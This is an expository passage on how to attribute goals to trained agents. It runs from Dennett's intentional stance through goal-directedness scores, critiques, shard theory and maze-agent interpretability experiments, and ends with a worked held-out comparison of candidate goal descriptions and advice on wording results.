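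Anything might be described as having a goal. Even a lectern stays exactly where it would stay if it wanted to be there. Dennett argues that attributing this desire adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move. Assuming that a chess program wants to win is much more useful, since it narrows the many legal moves in a typical position to perhaps half a dozen.

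Dennett also holds that the strategy's success is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. If they don't see that many other movements would have placed the same order for shares, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, we can use a maze agent's goal to predict that it will reach the same place by a new route after a wall moves.

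Two interpretations may still be about equally good, and Dennett accepts that there is then no fact about which is correct. This is more likely for simple systems. A thermostat's mechanism could regulate the water in a tank as well as the heat in a room, so little about it connects its states to temperature in particular. Giving a device more senses and more things to do rules out more interpretations, though in principle some alternatives always remain. Maze agents are closer to the thermostat than to these more complex devices. If an agent has only ever seen yellow lines, "reach the yellow object" and "reach whatever is bright in the green channel" fit its runs equally well, and only tests with objects of other colours can distinguish them.

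Others apply similar criteria to language models. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a language agent whose many conversations in a day have little in common unless its goal is to hold a party. Smith and colleagues hold that a model has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the model does. In their view, an explicit representation of the belief inside the network might be sufficient but is not necessary. They also warn that a change of context easily alters a model's beliefs, so an attribution that works after one prompt may fail after another.

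Fitting an agent's past runs is a low standard for attributing a goal to it. The online discussion *grokking the intentional stance* suggests that the goal should also have to predict behaviour in new kinds of situations. It adds that such predictions require further assumptions, for example about the agent's architecture and what its training tends to produce.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

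MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They use a noisy-rational model, as in inverse planning, to predict what an agent with a candidate goal would do. They choose the value of β that best fits the agent's behaviour, then measure how much better the model predicts each action than random guessing does:

goal-directedness = average total of [ln P(action | state, goal, best β) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)]

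The total covers all the decisions in a run, and the average is over runs.

In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives this move a probability of 80%. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

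Because β can adjust, doubling every reward leaves the score unchanged. β can also be negative, so a mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. A tester should therefore report whether the agent did better or worse than chance on the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small grid world. As they replaced more of an optimal agent's moves with random ones, its score fell towards zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the target area, though the agent still played optimally, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it. When they let the method search for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed high as the target area grew. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its moves better than the actual reward did.

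The result depends on which outcomes the tester considers. Any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, but that goal explains nothing. The score also covers only the states the agent visits, so in CoinRun's training levels, where the coin was always beside the end wall, "reach the coin" and "reach the end wall" would get nearly the same score. Two almost identical policies can also score very differently if different first moves lead them to spend their runs in different places.

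A high score also doesn't show whether an agent pursues something as an end or as a means. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent's choices affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, the agent scores at least as high for controlling tomorrow as for controlling next week. A low score could mean either that the agent doesn't have the goal or that it lacks the ability to achieve it. Everitt and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by comparing an agent's performance with the best its abilities allow, but they have to measure those abilities separately.

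### Whether there is an objective answer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such scores describe only how well an agent fits a model the observer has chosen, not an objective property of the agent. They offer several cases in which the definition seems to fail.

In one case, the maze contains no cheese, so no route is better than any other for a mouse that wants cheese, and wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that the score is zero for any goal the agent cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, which makes every behaviour equally goal-directed. This is true, but it is a weak objection if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend. A maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse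 wants cheese, but a tester can add cheese and test again.

In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer formalises the situation, since its choices could lead to different states of equal value. The formula gives the same answer either way. If both moves have the same value, the model gives each a probability of 1/2 for every β, so the score is zero whatever the mouse does. To find out whether the mouse is pursuing the black hole, a tester needs a maze in which the mouse can avoid it.

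Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. A tester can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for another food or delaying access to it, but each result leaves finer distinctions unresolved.

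Features have the same problem, as the dispute over what counts as texture showed, but testers can still measure the effect of smoothing a surface. Similarly, a tester can describe a goal only as precisely as the variants have tested it. If every maze contained the same yellow cheese, the evidence does not distinguish "seeks cheese" from "seeks yellow things".

Interaction with other agents makes a goal harder to identify. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and one moves away from it. It may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and an observer can't tell which without modelling what each mouse expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A tester can make it manageable by scripting one mouse's behaviour, but the result applies only to a mouse facing that script.

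Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe agents in realistic simulations and describe features of their behaviour, such as persistence, without attributing goals. But they are open to using the scores as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores only in suitable settings. This puts them closer to Dennett than their title suggests, since both accept that several interpretations can predict well. The tester chooses the candidate goals, the levels and the model of errors, but how well each goal then predicts the agent's behaviour is a matter of fact.

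### Several goals in one agent

An agent may also have several goals that apply in different situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's theory that human values are many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in certain contexts. In this theory, reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. If a friend's smile is rewarding, the thought of spending time with the friend becomes more influential in similar situations.

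The online overview *Shard Theory* applies the idea to reinforcement-learning agents in general. If reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it, training need not produce one goal that governs every situation. An agent that always finds cheese near a corner may learn to approach both the cheese and the corner, and the layout of a new maze may determine which of the two it approaches.

In a project that Turner supervised, Mini and colleagues studied a maze-solving network agent trained with cheese near the top-right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes, to the corner in others, and occasionally to neither.

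Three distances helped predict the agent's choice: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance to the cheese from the decision square, where the two routes separate, measured both in steps and in a straight line. Leaving out the distance between the cheese and the corner lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

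A single goal with two parts could explain some of this. An agent that values both the cheese and the corner, and discounts later rewards, will pass up cheese that is too far away. But its choice should depend only on the number of steps to each place, whereas the network's choices also varied with the straight-line distance to the cheese. The distance from the decision square to the corner alone predicted the network's choices no better than always guessing "cheese".

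This evidence for context-dependent goals is suggestive but not strong. The two distances to the cheese are closely related, and Mini and colleagues were less confident that the straight-line distance affected the choice. They repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions. In nine, a greater straight-line distance made the agent less likely to seek the cheese. It made no difference in three and made the agent slightly more likely to seek the cheese in one.

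More recent results show that a single scale can summarise many of an agent's choices. Brown and Young (2026) gave each of 24 coloured shapes a separate score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as σ(score of A − score of B). They fitted these scores to 108 agents, each trained to reach either one object or two different objects in succession. For 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This consistency was not guaranteed, because the agents never had to choose between objects in training.

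After training on a second object, the agents still valued features of the first that the second lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned to value the second object's other feature less. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

A consistent ranking doesn't rule out context-dependent goals. Each preference Brown and Young measured is an average over mazes with near and far objects. An agent could prefer crosses to rings on average but still choose a ring whenever the ring is much closer.

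### Looking for goals inside the network

Some researchers look for goals in a network's internal activity, hoping to predict behaviour in situations they cannot test. Mini and colleagues examined the maze network's activity at a point about halfway through, where it forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. They inspected the channels visually and found 11 that marked the cheese's position.

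To check whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the activity in them with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly, though not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

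Changing one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage could often send the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than either, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

Mini and colleagues also recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They calculated a similar difference for the corner. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not push the agent away. When they subtracted the cheese difference and added the corner difference at the same time, both effects appeared, which suggests that the two tendencies depend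 on partly separate mechanisms.

However, it is unclear whether these changes altered the agent's goal or its perception. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. A difference calculated in one maze worked in another only when the cheese was in nearly the same position in both, within about two squares. The subtraction may therefore have stopped the agent from detecting cheese in that position without making it less inclined to seek cheese.

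Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that internal activity can settle which goal an agent has. Different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. A goal may also depend partly on the surroundings, as when a mouse searches for cheese but represents it only as something yellow. To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and used classifiers to try to identify the task from each network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result is weak evidence against work like that of Mini and colleagues, who compared one network's activity in different mazes and then changed that activity to see what happened.

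Internal evidence can still mislead, as the CoinRun value estimate did when it peaked beside a wall that the agent then passed through. It can also depend on when the tester looks. Arghal and colleagues located the goal square from GPT-OSS-20B's activations to within two squares on average, even on 15-by-15 grids. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%, while accuracy at decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. A tester who looked only after the reasoning might underestimate how clearly the model had represented the goal's position beforehand.

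### Comparing one goal with a context-dependent rule

A tester can compare a single goal with a context-dependent rule by fitting both to one set of levels and scoring them on another. Suppose there are 200 mazes in which the cheese and the corner lie in different directions. The tester uses 100 of them to estimate how often the agent departs from "go to the cheese", and to find a rule that might predict its behavior better, such as "go to the cheese if it is within 10 steps of the decision square, otherwise go to the corner". The tester finalizes both descriptions, including their error rates, before looking at the other 100 mazes.

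In those mazes, the agent goes to the cheese 70 times, and the distance rule predicts its choice correctly 95 times. Each description's score is its log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities it gave to the agent's actual choices. A score closer to zero is better.

| Description | Calculation | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100 × ln 0.5 | −69.3 |
| Cheese, with 30% error | 70 × ln 0.7 + 30 × ln 0.3 | −61.1 |
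| Distance rule, with 5% error | 95 × ln 0.95 + 5 × ln 0.05 | −19.9 |

The single goal predicts the agent's choices only slightly better than random choice does. Those choices are more than 10¹⁷ times as likely under the distance rule as under the single goal, so the "30% error" was mostly a predictable response to distance.

The separate mazes are needed because a rule with enough conditions can fit any set of runs. A list of the agent's choices in the first 100 mazes would fit those mazes perfectly but predict nothing about the next 100. For the same reason, a tester should not try dozens of rules on the second set and report only the best. The score also penalises overconfidence. If the distance rule had allowed for only 1% error, the same 95 correct predictions would have scored −24.0.

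The difference is smaller for the real maze network. If each method's predictions were all equally likely to be right, always guessing "cheese" (71.4% accuracy) would score about −59.9 per 100 mazes, and using the three distances (82.4%) would score about −46.5. Using the distances improved the predictions, but they were still wrong in more than one maze in six. Chance or other features of the maze must account for those errors.

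A further test should use mazes in which the remaining descriptions predict different choices. For example, the tester can put the cheese just behind a long wall, so that it is 3 squares away in a straight line but 20 steps away through the maze. A rule based on steps then predicts that the agent will go to the corner, while one based on straight-line distance predicts that it will go to the cheese. Moving the corner closer without moving the cheese tests the two-part goal, because an agent that weighs both rewards should then choose the corner more often.

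No such comparison can exclude every rival description, because any goal fits any behaviour if the tester allows a contrived enough planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Some descriptions also differ only in wording. For example, "one goal that depends on distance" and "two goals with a rule for choosing between them" may make exactly the same predictions. If two descriptions make different predictions but remain about equally good after further tests, the tester should report both.

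### Wording the result

"The agent wants cheese" is a poor report of these results, because it doesn't state where the claim applies, which other explanations the tester excluded or what the agent should do next. For the invented example, a tester could write:

We developed a rule that one trained agent goes to the cheese when the cheese is within 10 steps of the decision square and to the top-right corner otherwise. We then tested the agent in 100 new mazes of the same type, and its choices matched the rule with five exceptions. The rule predicted its choices much better than "seeks the cheese, with errors" or random choice. We have not tested whether the agent responds to cheese or to anything yellow. We predict that moving the cheese from 8 to 12 steps away, with nothing else changed, will usually send the agent to the corner.

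Another researcher can test this prediction. If the agent still goes to the cheese at 12 steps in most mazes, the rule is wrong or its threshold is too low.
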